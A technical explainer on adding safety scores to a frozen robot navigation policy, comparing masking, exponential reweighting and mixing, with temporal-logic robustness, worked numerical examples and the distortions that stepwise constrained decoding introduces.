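# Reweighting a Frozen Policy's Actions with Safety Scores, and What It Costs in Task Success

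## What is a frozen policy, and how can its actions be scored for safety?

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a policy is the part of a system that selects the next action. It takes in sensor readings and, in many recent robots, an instruction in ordinary language, and it returns a probability for each available action. These probabilities form the action distribution. A frozen policy's parameters stay fixed after training, and the people who deploy it work only with the probabilities it outputs.

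Before the machine acts, a separate program can give each candidate action a safety score, which measures how well the action's predicted result keeps a stated rule. The designer can then adjust the action probabilities without changing the model, by removing unsafe actions from the distribution, lowering their probability, or raising that of safer ones. Because training tuned the original probabilities to the task, the altered ones may serve it less well. For example, a robot could obey every rule but fail to find the object it was searching for.

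### A policy that looks for a mug

A household robot is told to "find a mug", and its owner has marked certain zones of the floor as off limits. Existing policies can follow this instruction. Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPOC*, trained one to imitate shortest paths through simulated houses, and it can search a house for a mug, drive up to it and pick it up. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PoliFormer*, trained another by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Both policies choose from a short list of moves. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, list the navigation moves they share: 0.2 metres forward or backward, and a turn on the spot of 30 or 6 degrees to either side. A probability distribution over a finite set of moves like this is called a categorical distribution.

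The network does not produce the probabilities directly. Its last layer gives one number per action, the logit, which can be positive or negative and has no natural scale. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of action i, and a sum that runs over all the actions j, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for moving ahead, 1.0 for turning left, 0.5 for turning right and −0.5 for backing up. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.61, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.05. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, because adding the same constant to all four logits multiplies each exponential and their sum by the same factor.

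The robot now samples an action from the distribution, or takes the most likely one. The four numbers don't account for the marked zones, because the policy has no input through which the owner could specify them. The policy may still steer around some hazards because the paths in its training data did.

### Why leave the policy as it is?

A safety rule could instead be trained into the policy. One reason not to do this is the amount of data and computation required. PoliFormer was trained on hundreds of millions of interactions with simulated environments, spread over several machines. Fine-tuning an existing policy takes less, but each new rule still requires data, a simulator and computing time.

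The rules may also be set after the policy is trained. The owner may close off the nursery on the day the robot arrives, or change her mind the week after. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) tested *SafeDec*, a method for imposing rules on frozen navigation policies, with forbidden regions drawn at random at the start of each run, so no policy could have learned them beforehand.

Training also gives no guarantee. *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024) trained a trajectory-generating model on the text of the rule along with the robot's states and actions, using 20,000 trajectories in a flat world with a few target regions and one obstacle. In tests of 100 generated trajectories for each of three rules, the share that kept the rule was 26%, 75% and 71%, compared with 14%, 41% and 46% for a model trained on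 the same data without seeing the rule. Training helped a good deal, but the model still broke the rule it followed best a quarter of the time. It kept rules less often when they were edited to name different regions from those in training, though the paper reports this only as an observation, without a figure. This was a small experiment with one architecture, and better training might do much better. The SafeDec paper reports a milder shortfall in a larger system, SafeVLA, a robot policy that still had a measurable safety cost in SafeDec's tests despite being trained with explicit penalties for unsafe behaviour.

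Keeping the policy frozen avoids retraining but requires other work. Someone has to state the safety rule precisely, in terms of quantities such as position and speed. The robot needs a way to determine its location. The designer needs access to the policy's logits, which a vendor may not offer, and a way to predict what each action will do.

### From a rule to a score for each action

That last requirement doesn't arise when the output is text. A program can check whether a language model's next token fits a grammar by looking at the token. But whether "move ahead" is safe depends on where the robot is and which way it faces. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, a plain-language companion to SafeDec, explains that the policy outputs actions while the rule concerns states, so the checker has to simulate the states an action leads to.

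A dynamics model is a function f that takes the current state xₜ and an action aₜ and predicts the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ). SafeDec uses the unicycle model, a standard simplification in robotics. Its state is a position and a heading. A forward move of 0.2 metres shifts the position by 0.2 times the cosine of the heading along one axis and 0.2 times the sine along the other, and a turn changes only the heading. The model omits wheel slip, momentum and furniture.

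For each action on the menu, the program then predicts the next state, runs a checker that evaluates the rule on that state, and stores the number it returns. Suppose the robot is 0.1 metres from the edge of a marked zone and facing it squarely, and the number is the distance to the zone, counted as negative inside. With the invented logits from above, the results are:

| Action | Logit | Probability | Predicted distance to the zone |
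|---|---|---|---|
| Move ahead | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.1 m |
| Turn left | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.1 m |
| Turn right | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.1 m |
| Back up | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 m |

The policy's most likely action is the one that breaks the rule. A yes-or-no checker would separate it from the other three, but the distance also ranks backing up above turning on the spot. Whether that ranking helps depends on the task. If the mug is on the far side of the zone, turning is more useful than backing up, though both are safe.

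### Writing the rule down

"Keep out of the zone" is a condition on a whole journey, and many household rules are more involved. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for such conditions. It goes back to Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, who adapted an older logic of timed events to quantities that vary continuously. Its smallest unit is the predicate, an inequality about a measured quantity, such as "the distance to the zone is greater than 0". The usual connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) join predicates together, and three further operators deal with time:

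- "Always", written G[a,b] φ, requires the condition φ to hold at every step from a to b.
- "Eventually", written F[a,b] φ, requires φ to hold at one or more of those steps.
- "Until", written φ U[a,b] ψ, requires ψ to come true at some step between a and b, and φ to hold up to that point.

Without an interval, the operator covers the whole record, as in four rules from the SafeDec experiments. Avoidance is G(¬R₁ ∧ ¬R₂ ∧ …), where Rᵢ means "the robot is in region i". A geofence, which confines the robot to a set of permitted regions, is G(R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ …). An ordering rule, G(¬R₂) ∨ (¬R₂ U R₁), requires the robot to visit region 1 before entering region 2, or to stay out of region 2 for good. The most complex rule forbids the robot from returning to a region it has left. By design, none of the four requires the robot to reach a particular place. Looking one step ahead can show that an action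 enters a forbidden region, but not whether the robot will "eventually reach a charger within 60 time steps", an example that Yüksel and Aksaray use to argue for scoring over a longer future.

### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a signal satisfies a rule doesn't show how close the signal came to breaking it. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives an example with two signals and the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must climb above 10 within two time units. Both signals comply, but a little noise added to one of them breaks the rule because its peak was barely above 10. The paper uses Metric Temporal Logic, a close relative of STL, and proposes replacing the verdict with a number called robustness. This number is built from signed distances, which are positive when the signal lies inside the permitted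 set and negative when it lies outside.

The definition is recursive, so the score of a long rule comes from the scores of its parts. In the form that Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, give for signals sampled at regular steps, with ρ for robustness:

- For a predicate "μ is greater than c", ρ is the value of μ minus c.
- For ¬φ, ρ is −ρ(φ).
- For φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ). For φ ∨ ψ it is the larger.
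- For G[a,b] φ, ρ is the minimum of ρ(φ) over the steps from a to b. For F[a,b] φ it is the maximum.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, the program considers each step t from a to b, takes the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t and the lowest ρ(φ) up to and including t, and keeps the largest result.

"Always" thus joins all the time steps with "and", while "eventually" uses "or". For example, the table shows five steps in which the robot passes a marked zone on its way into the kitchen. The upper row gives the robot's distance from the zone, and the kitchen row gives how far it is inside the kitchen, with negative values while it is still outside.

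| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the zone (m) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lowest distance so far (m) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Depth inside the kitchen (m) | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Smaller of the two rows above (m) | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

"Always outside the zone" scores 0.3, the minimum of the distances. If the rule instead required half a metre of clearance throughout, each distance would drop by 0.5 and the score would be −0.2, meaning the robot came 20 centimetres too close. "Eventually in the kitchen" scores 0.6, the maximum depth. "Outside the zone until in the kitchen" scores 0.3, the maximum of the bottom row.

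*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) states as a theorem that a signal with a positive score satisfies the rule and one with a negative score violates it. A score of exactly zero does not settle the question. When the predicates are true distances, the size of the score also matters. Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a signal has a positive robustness score, any other signal that stays closer to it than that score also satisfies the rule. With a score of 0.3 metres, the robot's position could therefore be off by just under 30 centimetres at every step without breaking the rule.

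STL also allows predicates that are not distances, but the size of the score then needs more careful interpretation. If a rule joins "stay out of the zone" with "keep below half a metre per second", the minimum compares metres with metres per second, and the part with smaller numbers will usually set the score. Rewriting the speed limit in centimetres per second would change which part sets it. The designer has to put the parts on a common scale by hand, because the definition doesn't specify one.

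Robustness takes little time to compute, which matters when a robot needs a score for each action at every step. STLCG++ evaluates all the time windows in a record at once instead of stepping backwards through it. SafeDec uses STLCG++ as its checker and reports that it adds about a hundred-thousandth of a second per step.

### How the past can cap the score

Minimum and maximum each select a single value, so in the worked record the score for "always outside the zone" depends on step 2 alone. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls such a moment the critical time point and traces it through nested rules. The critical time point of the "until" rule above is also step 2, although the maximum in the bottom row falls at step 4. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) treats this dependence on a single moment as a defect,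 because good behaviour elsewhere in the record adds nothing to the score.

The defect affects a policy that uses robustness to choose its next action. This effect follows from the definitions, and the SafeDec experiments do not measure it. The SafeDec formula scores a candidate action over the whole history, from the starting state to the predicted next one. Let m be the worst margin so far under an "always" rule, and let d(a) be the predicted margin after action a. The score of a is then min(m, d(a)), so all actions with a predicted margin of m or better receive the same score, m.

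This does little harm before any violation. Once a robot has passed the zone at a distance of 0.3 metres, staying two metres away no longer raises its score, but an action that would bring it closer than 0.3 metres still scores lower than the rest.

After a violation, scores taken over the whole history can stop distinguishing between actions. Suppose the robot has strayed 0.3 metres into the zone and has since returned to 0.1 metres inside the edge, facing out. Moving ahead would take it out of the zone, to a margin of 0.1. Turning would leave it at −0.1, and backing up would return it to −0.3. Over the whole history, all four actions score −0.3, because that is the lowest margin so far. A method that shifts each logit by an amount depending on the score now adds the same constant to every logit, which, as noted earlier, leaves the softmax distribution unchanged. The robot then follows the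 original policy as if the owner had marked nothing, unless some action would take it deeper than it has already been. A method that deletes every action with a negative score does worse, because it deletes all four and needs some other way to act.

People who build monitors for running systems know the same arithmetic. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must always stay below 10. The standard monitor reports the best robustness still attainable. This value starts near 8, drops below zero at time 20 when the vehicle breaks the limit, reaches −5 at time 30, and stays there for the rest of the run. It doesn't change when the vehicle slows to a legal speed at time 35 or when it speeds again between 40 and 45.

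Scoring only the predicted next state removes the cap. This loses nothing for avoidance and geofencing, whose requirements are the same at every step, but it cannot enforce the no-return and ordering rules, which depend on the past. Some monitors instead reset after each violation. Zhang and colleagues measure how close the present moment itself is to causing a violation, which keeps the history and still responds to what the vehicle is doing now. An average over time also responds to the present, but a long stretch of safe behavior can offset a brief violation.

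It is hard to tell from published results how much the cap matters in practice. The usual measure, the constraint satisfaction rate, is the share of episodes in which the robot never breaks the rule. A single violation fails the episode, whether the robot then leaves the forbidden zone at once or keeps moving around in it. Task success might even improve, since the policy then acts with almost no interference for the rest of the episode. Counting the steps spent inside forbidden zones would show the effect.

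### Other sources of scores

Robustness requires a rule written as inequalities, and many sensible instructions, such as "do not carry the mug carelessly", are hard to write this way. For these, a designer can train a classifier on examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier takes the current observation and a candidate action and returns a score between 0 and 1. If it judges the action directly, it needs no dynamics model. But its score doesn't come with a guarantee like the one for robustness, whose sign shows whether the rule is satisfied. A score of 0.9 reflects the labels and the training examples, and it may mean very little in a room unlike any the classifier was trained on.

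A simulator can also serve as a verifier. The program copies the current situation into the simulator, tries one action, lets the simulation run for a while, and checks the resulting record against the rule. In a computer game, the simulator can be the game itself, so the prediction is exact unless something random happens. For a robot, the simulator is a model of the house, which may be more or less accurate. The amount of computation grows with the number of actions and the length of each simulated run.

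Simulating past the next step requires a way to choose the later actions. Yüksel and Aksaray use a second policy, built only to satisfy the rule. Their score for a candidate action is 1 if the robot can take the action, switch to this second policy, and finish with positive robustness for the complete journey. Otherwise it is 0. An action that makes it impossible to reach the charger in time scores 0, even if the next position is harmless. If the second policy is too cautious or unskilled, some actions will score 0 even though a better policy could have recovered from them.

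When the world is partly random, the same action may turn out well or badly, so the natural score is an estimated probability of staying safe. Let P_H(s,a) be the probability of keeping the rule over the next H steps after taking action a in state s. It can be defined recursively as the sum, over all possible next states s′, of the product of three factors: the probability that a leads to s′, an indicator that is 1 if s′ is permitted and 0 otherwise, and the average of P_{H−1}(s′,a′) over the actions a′ that the continuing policy would take in s′. When no steps remain, the probability is 1.

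A program can estimate this probability by simulating many continuations and counting how many keep the rule. If 95 out of 100 do, the estimate is 0.95 with a standard error of about 0.02, so a hundred runs cannot reliably distinguish a 95% chance of safety from a 96% chance. A network trained to predict the probability is faster but has the weaknesses of a learned classifier. The probability also depends on which policy acts next. An action may be 99% safe if a cautious controller takes over and 70% safe if the original policy continues. If the dynamics and the policy that acts next are both deterministic, the probability can only be 0 or 1, and Yüksel and Aksaray's score is this special case.

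These kinds of score use different scales. Robustness is measured in the rule's units, such as metres, and has no upper limit. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and a verifier's verdict takes only two values. The safety weight sets how strongly the score counts relative to the policy's own preferences, so a weight that works for one kind of score will not carry over to another.

### Where the idea comes from

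Engineers put checks between capable controllers and machines long before the robots described here. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a monitor watches an advanced controller run the system, and a simpler controller with proven safety takes over when the advanced one is about to cause trouble. The engineer then has to prove only the simple part correct. Simplex replaces the advanced controller's choice without considering what else that controller might have done. The comparison method in SafeDec follows the same pattern, with a harmless default such as turning in place.

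Reweighting with safety scores multiplies a policy's action probabilities by a second set of judgements about the same actions. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith et al., 2013) used this step earlier to learn from a person's feedback, which labels an agent's actions right or wrong. The method converts the labels into a probability that each action is the best one, then multiplies the agent's own action probabilities by the result. Griffith and colleagues tested it with a simulated teacher so that they could vary how often the feedback came and how often it was correct. They aimed to speed up learning, not to make the agent safer, and the agent's policy was not frozen but kept learning throughout.

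In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh and colleagues computed a safety monitor, called a shield, from a temporal logic rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or corrects a forbidden choice after the agent has made it. It works both during and after training, so an agent can learn to adapt to it, which a frozen policy cannot do.

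The recent robot work most directly follows methods for language models, which also choose from a categorical distribution, but over tokens instead of moves. Constrained decoding gives zero probability to any token that would break a required format, and developers use it to make models produce valid code or data files. DExperts (Liu et al., 2021) uses other language models to shift the next-token probabilities away from toxic text without forbidding any word. SafeDec draws on both lines of work. As a reason for wanting to adjust probabilities without forbidding tokens, it cites a finding from the DExperts work that hard filtering made text less fluent and less varied, while steering the probabilities reduced toxicity and kept the text fluent.

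## What do masking, reweighting and mixing do to the probabilities?

Once every candidate action has a safety score, the designer has to decide how the scores should change the policy's probabilities. Masking, reweighting and mixing can produce very different behaviour from the same scores. For example, suppose the robot is again 0.1 metres from a marked zone and facing it, but has only three actions. The score is still the predicted distance to the zone in metres.

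| Action | Policy's probability | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Move ahead | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Turn | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Back up | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Masking removes moving ahead and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.3. The robot then turns with probability 0.67 and backs up with probability 0.33, so turning is still twice as likely as backing up. Fallback filtering instead substitutes a preset safe action whenever the policy picks "ahead". If that action is turning, the probability of turning rises to 0.9 and the probability of backing up stays at 0.1.

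Reweighting keeps all three actions and multiplies each probability by exp(w × s), where s is the score and w is the safety weight, then renormalises. In a program, this means adding w × s to each logit before the softmax.

### Why the factor is exponential

Many other factors also grow with the score, but the exponential one changes the policy as little as possible for a required level of safety.

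The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution q and the policy's distribution p, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σₐ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a)).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q uses an action to which p gives no probability. The level of safety is the average score under q, E_q[s] = Σₐ q(a) s(a). The problem is to find the q with the smallest KL divergence from p among all distributions whose average score is at least some floor c. The solution is

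q_w(a) = p(a) exp(w s(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ_b p(b) exp(w s(b)).

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this in a few lines for an average score that must equal a fixed value, and the same algebra covers a floor. The definition of q_w gives log(q_w(a)/p(a)) = w s(a) − log Z. For any competing distribution q, it follows that

log(q(a)/p(a)) = log(q(a)/q_w(a)) + w s(a) − log Z.

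Averaging both sides over q turns the logarithms into KL divergences:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_w) + w E_q[s] − log Z.

Setting q equal to q_w gives KL(q_w‖p) = w E_{q_w}[s] − log Z, and subtracting this from the line above leaves

KL(q‖p) − KL(q_w‖p) = KL(q‖q_w) + w (E_q[s] − E_{q_w}[s]).

We now choose a positive w for which q_w has an average score of exactly c. Any competitor that meets the floor has an average score of at least c, so the last term cannot be negative. The KL term on the right is positive unless q and q_w are the same, so every such competitor is farther from the policy than q_w.

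Such a weight exists for any floor between the policy's own average score and the highest score on the menu, because the average score rises continuously from its original value towards the highest score as w increases from zero. The rate of increase equals the variance of the scores under q_w. If the policy already meets the floor, the weight is zero and the action probabilities stay the same.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) maximizes the average score under a fixed limit on KL divergence. Its proof shows that the best distribution is again q_w, with the weight set so that the divergence equals that limit.

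*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives q_w as the unique distribution q that maximises the average score minus KL(q‖p)/w, so the weight w sets the trade-off between safety score and departure from the policy p. Dymetman notes that researchers in statistical physics, control theory and language-model training each arrived at this distribution, largely independently.

How useful the result is depends on its two definitions. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, but not how the change affects the task. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) describes staying close to the original model as a common way to keep generated text good. It is reasonable to guess that small changes also preserve a robot's skill, but a small change at a doorway can make the whole search fail.

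The more serious weakness is that a floor on the average score doesn't tightly limit the chance of breaking the rule, because a wide margin on one action can make up for a violation on another. If the designer sets the floor at 0.1 metres, the required weight is 4.9, and the probabilities become 0.36 for moving ahead, 0.27 for turning and 0.36 for backing up. The average score is then 0.1, but the robot enters the zone more than a third of the time. Always turning also averages 0.1 and never enters the zone, but its KL divergence from the policy is 1.61, compared with 0.32 for the reweighted distribution.

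### What happens as the weight grows

A yes-or-no score avoids this problem. If safe actions score 1 and unsafe ones 0, the average score is the probability of choosing a safe action. Reweighting then multiplies the weight of every safe action by the same factor, exp(w), so turning stays twice as likely as backing up at any w. The probability of moving ahead is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 exp(w)), which is 0.46 at w = 1 and 0.015 at w = 5. As w increases, this probability approaches zero and the result approaches masking.

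Khalifa and colleagues get the same result by requiring a yes-or-no score to average exactly 1. The closest distribution that meets this requirement is the original one, restricted to permitted outputs and renormalised. So masking is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that rules out every action predicted to be unsafe. This divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy already gave to safe actions, here −log 0.3, or 1.20.

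A graded score has a different limit. At weight 10, the three factors are 0.37, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying them by the policy's probabilities gives 0.26, 0.54 and 2.01, and dividing these by their sum, 2.81, gives the new distribution. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Method | Ahead | Turn | Back up | Average score | KL from policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy unchanged | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0 |
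| Masking | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| Reweighting, weight 5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Reweighting, weight 10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 1.21 |
| Reweighting, weight 20 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 2.11 |
| Equal mix with softmax(10 × score) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

Reweighting at weight 10 and masking move the action probabilities almost equally far from the policy's. Reweighting gives a wider average margin, while masking reduces the chance of a predicted violation to zero.

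As the weight grows further, all the probability moves to the action with the highest score. Action i overtakes action j once the weight exceeds log(pⱼ/pᵢ) / (sᵢ − sⱼ), so the policy's preference only delays the change. Backing up overtakes turning at a weight of 3.5 and overtakes moving ahead at 4.9. Turning overtakes moving ahead only at 6.3, when backing up is already the most likely action. A robot that always takes its most likely action therefore drives into the zone at weights below 4.9 and backs away at higher weights. It never turns, although it would under masking. Even if the robot samples its actions, the probability of turning never exceeds 0.27 at any weight.

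If the mug is on the far side of the zone, the robot has to turn and go round. At weight 20 it backs away 96 times out of 100, and moving back one step doesn't fix this, because the factors depend only on the differences between scores. At a distance of five metres the three scores would be 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2, with the same gaps as before. If the policy's preferences also stayed the same, the robot would still back away, even though every action would be safe.

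The designer can prevent this by capping the score at a margin that counts as safe enough. With a cap of 0.1 metres, backing up scores no more than turning, and a weight of 20 gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32, close to those from masking. Five metres away, all three actions reach the cap, so the policy's probabilities don't change.

SafeDec already caps its score at the worst margin so far, but that cap depends on where the robot has been. If the robot has never come within three metres of a zone, moving to 2.8 metres away lowers the score, so weighting the score heavily discourages a harmless move.

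### Mixing adds where reweighting multiplies

Mixing, which researchers have used with game-playing agents, averages the policy's distribution with a second distribution, u, built from the safety scores alone. Applying the softmax to 10 times each score gives u probabilities of 0.02 for moving ahead, 0.12 for turning and 0.87 for backing up. If u has weight λ in the average, the new probabilities are (1 − λ) p(a) + λ u(a).

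An equal mix leaves the probability of moving ahead at 0.36. Making the safety distribution sharper hardly helps, because the mix always keeps half of the policy's original 0.7. Only a larger λ can lower the probability much further. If a robot meets five such moments in an episode, independently of one another, the probability that it avoids the zone every time is 0.11 under the equal mix, 0.62 under reweighting at weight 10, and 0.99 at weight 20.

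Mixing also brings back actions that the policy had almost excluded, because an action needs support from only the policy or the score, while reweighting requires both, at least at moderate weights. For example, the navigation policies in SafeDec's tests have an "end" action, which is usually safe because it stops the search. Suppose the policy gives it a probability of 0.001, subtracted from the probability of backing up, and it scores 0.1, the same as turning. Reweighting at weight 10 leaves its probability at about 0.001. The equal mix raises it to 0.05, so after 20 such steps the robot has probably ended the search.

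### SafeDec's two rules

Kapoor and colleagues tested one masking rule and one reweighting rule. The masking rule, hard constrained decoding, sets an action's logit to minus infinity if the predicted path would violate the specification. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives that action zero probability and raises the other actions' probabilities by the same factor.

The reweighting rule, robustness constrained decoding, changes each logit zᵢ to

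zᵢ + β exp(α rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the robustness score and α and β are positive numbers chosen by the designer. The softmax then takes the exponential of the new logit, so the rule multiplies each probability by exp(β exp(α rᵢ)). The score passes through two exponentials. This is still reweighting in the sense of the derivation above, with weight β, but the score is now exp(α r) instead of r.

When α r is small, exp(α r) is close to 1 + α r. The constant 1 raises every logit equally, so it has no effect, and the result is close to ordinary reweighting with weight α × β. In the three-action example, α = 1 and β = 10 give probabilities of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.80, not far from the result at weight 10. With α = 10 and β = 1, the product is the same, but the probability of backing up is within one part in ten million of 1. A weight of 10 is therefore hard to interpret without the value of α, which the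 SafeDec paper does not state.

The added term is always positive, so the rule never lowers an unsafe action's logit, although Kapoor and colleagues call it a soft penalty. An unsafe action's boost shrinks towards zero as the predicted violation deepens, and the action loses probability only because other actions gain more. This limits the rule's effect near a boundary. An action just outside the zone gets a boost of about β, and one far inside gets almost none, so their relative odds change by a factor of at most exp(β), which is 2.7 when β = 1. If moving ahead led deep into the zone and the two alternatives were barely safe, moving ahead would still have a probability of 0.46.

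The opposite happens far from the zone. For pairs of actions whose predicted margins differ by 0.2 metres, the table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies the odds of choosing the one with the wider margin.

| Margins compared | Reweighting, weight 10 | SafeDec's rule, α = 1, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 m and 0.1 m | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 m and 1.1 m | 7.4 | 230 |
| 2.9 m and 3.1 m | 7.4 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

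Only the top row involves a violation, and SafeDec's rule intervenes least there. At three metres, it almost rules out the action with the narrower margin, even though both actions are safe. The robots in SafeDec's tests still completed most of their tasks, which suggests that α or the margins were small enough to avoid this extreme.

Kapoor and colleagues' reason for leaving every action some probability is that the dynamics model may be slightly wrong. An action that looks unsafe may then be fine, and the robot can still take it, whereas masking would have removed it.

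### When the score is a probability

Robustness needs a weight because its units have nothing to do with probability. A score that is itself a probability of staying safe can multiply the policy's probabilities directly. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, define a shielded policy this way:

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s).

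The denominator is the policy's overall probability of choosing safely, Σₐ P(safe|s,a) π(a|s). By Bayes' rule, the result is the probability that the policy chose a, given that the choice was safe. A small program of logical rules computes P(safe|s,a), and neural networks can supply the uncertain facts it uses, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead.

In the paper's driving example, the policy accelerates with probability 0.5. The sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards one causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If all the other actions were completely safe, the shield would lower the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.22.

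The formula for the shielded policy is reweighting with log P(safe|s,a) as the score and a weight of 1. If P(safe|s,a) is always 0 or 1, this is the same as masking. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, as judged by the safety model. This follows because the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average.

Reweighting never makes the policy less safe, but this is a modest guarantee. In the simplified driving case, reweighting raises the chance of a safe choice from 0.64 to 0.84. An action that is 95% safe keeps almost all of its probability, yet a policy that repeated it 20 times would avoid harm only 36% of the time. Raising P(safe|s,a) to a power w makes the strength of the reweighting adjustable. As w grows, the probability concentrates on the safest action.

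Yang and colleagues designed the shield for training, where its differentiable formula lets gradients pass through it to the policy. The formula uses only the policy's output probabilities, so the shield would also work on a frozen policy.

### One step at a time, or the whole journey

All these calculations adjust the action probabilities at a single step, but a safety rule usually concerns the whole trajectory. Kapoor and colleagues therefore define their ideal as the policy's distribution over complete action sequences, with the sequences that break the rule removed and the rest renormalised. Masking unsafe actions one step at a time generally gives a different distribution.

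Suppose the policy chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and neither action breaks the safety rule immediately. The policy goes on to follow the rule 10% of the time after A and always after B. Stepwise masking removes neither action, so A keeps its probability of 0.9. Safe sequences that begin with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and those that begin with B have 0.1. Conditioning on the whole sequence being safe therefore gives A a probability of 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47.

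The robot can still keep the rule after masking leads it down A, as long as a safe action remains at every later step. But it has to follow continuations that the policy would rarely have chosen. If rare choices are also poorly trained, these continuations are the part of the policy's behaviour that training shaped least.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show that when a language model must produce text in a fixed format, the exact probability of a next token a is proportional to p(a) × c(a), where c(a) is the chance that the unconstrained model would complete the text validly after a. Stepwise masking replaces c(a) with 1 whenever a valid completion exists, however unlikely it is.

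Their example uses a grammar that accepts the string 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1. They asked a model for a binary string that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without the grammar. With stepwise masking, only 30% of its strings ended in 1, because masking allowed 0 as the first digit and the grammar then permitted only 00000. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the simplest version of the arithmetic in *The Parser Already Knows*. If the model picks every digit at random, each of the grammar's 17 strings should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

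The SafeDec paper cites Park and colleagues against methods that filter actions after the policy has chosen them. But Park and colleagues criticize stepwise masking, which hard constrained decoding uses.

The size of the distortion depends on the policy and the rule. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that stepwise masking is exact only if c(a) is the same for every permitted action. They measured the distortion by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs, which runs from 0 to 1. It reached 0.996 for a language model writing nested brackets, and lay between 0.17 and 0.68 for small sets of valid JSON, a common data format.

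The bracket result is an extreme case, because the unmasked model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. The gap between masking and exact conditioning cannot be that large for robots that already keep a rule most of the time. Both methods give each safe sequence at least the probability that the policy gave it, so the two distributions overlap by at least the rate at which the policy keeps the rule on its own. SafeDec's unmodified policies kept the rules in 68% to 84% of runs, so the gap is at most 0.32, assuming accurate predictions and an available safe action at every step. A gap of that size could still affect task success.

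Correcting the distortion requires an estimate of c(a). Park and colleagues generate many complete outputs and lower the estimate for a beginning each time it leads to invalid text. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method can take thousands of samples to start converging. On one task, the method was further from the target after 100 samples than plain masking was. The paper's alternative starts with an output generated with masking, regenerates part of it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability under the model.

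Neither procedure suits a moving robot, which cannot undo a step and try another. The robot could test action sequences in a simulator, but the policy's later actions depend on future camera images, so the simulator would have to predict images as well as positions.

A learned estimate is more practical. Özgü and colleagues generated 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, labelled every step by whether the finished output was valid, and trained a small model to predict the label. At run time, they add the logarithm of its prediction to the logits that remain after masking. On average, the KL divergence from the exact distribution was a fifth to a quarter of that for masking alone, and generation took at most 25% longer.

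The robot equivalent is the probability of keeping the rule over many future steps. Multiplying each action's probability by it gives a probabilistic shield with a longer horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that such shields can look several steps ahead, but that specifying the future exactly may be cumbersome. A network that learns to estimate this probability would also need the forbidden zones as an input, because a household's zones may move between runs, whereas a grammar stays fixed over thousands of outputs.

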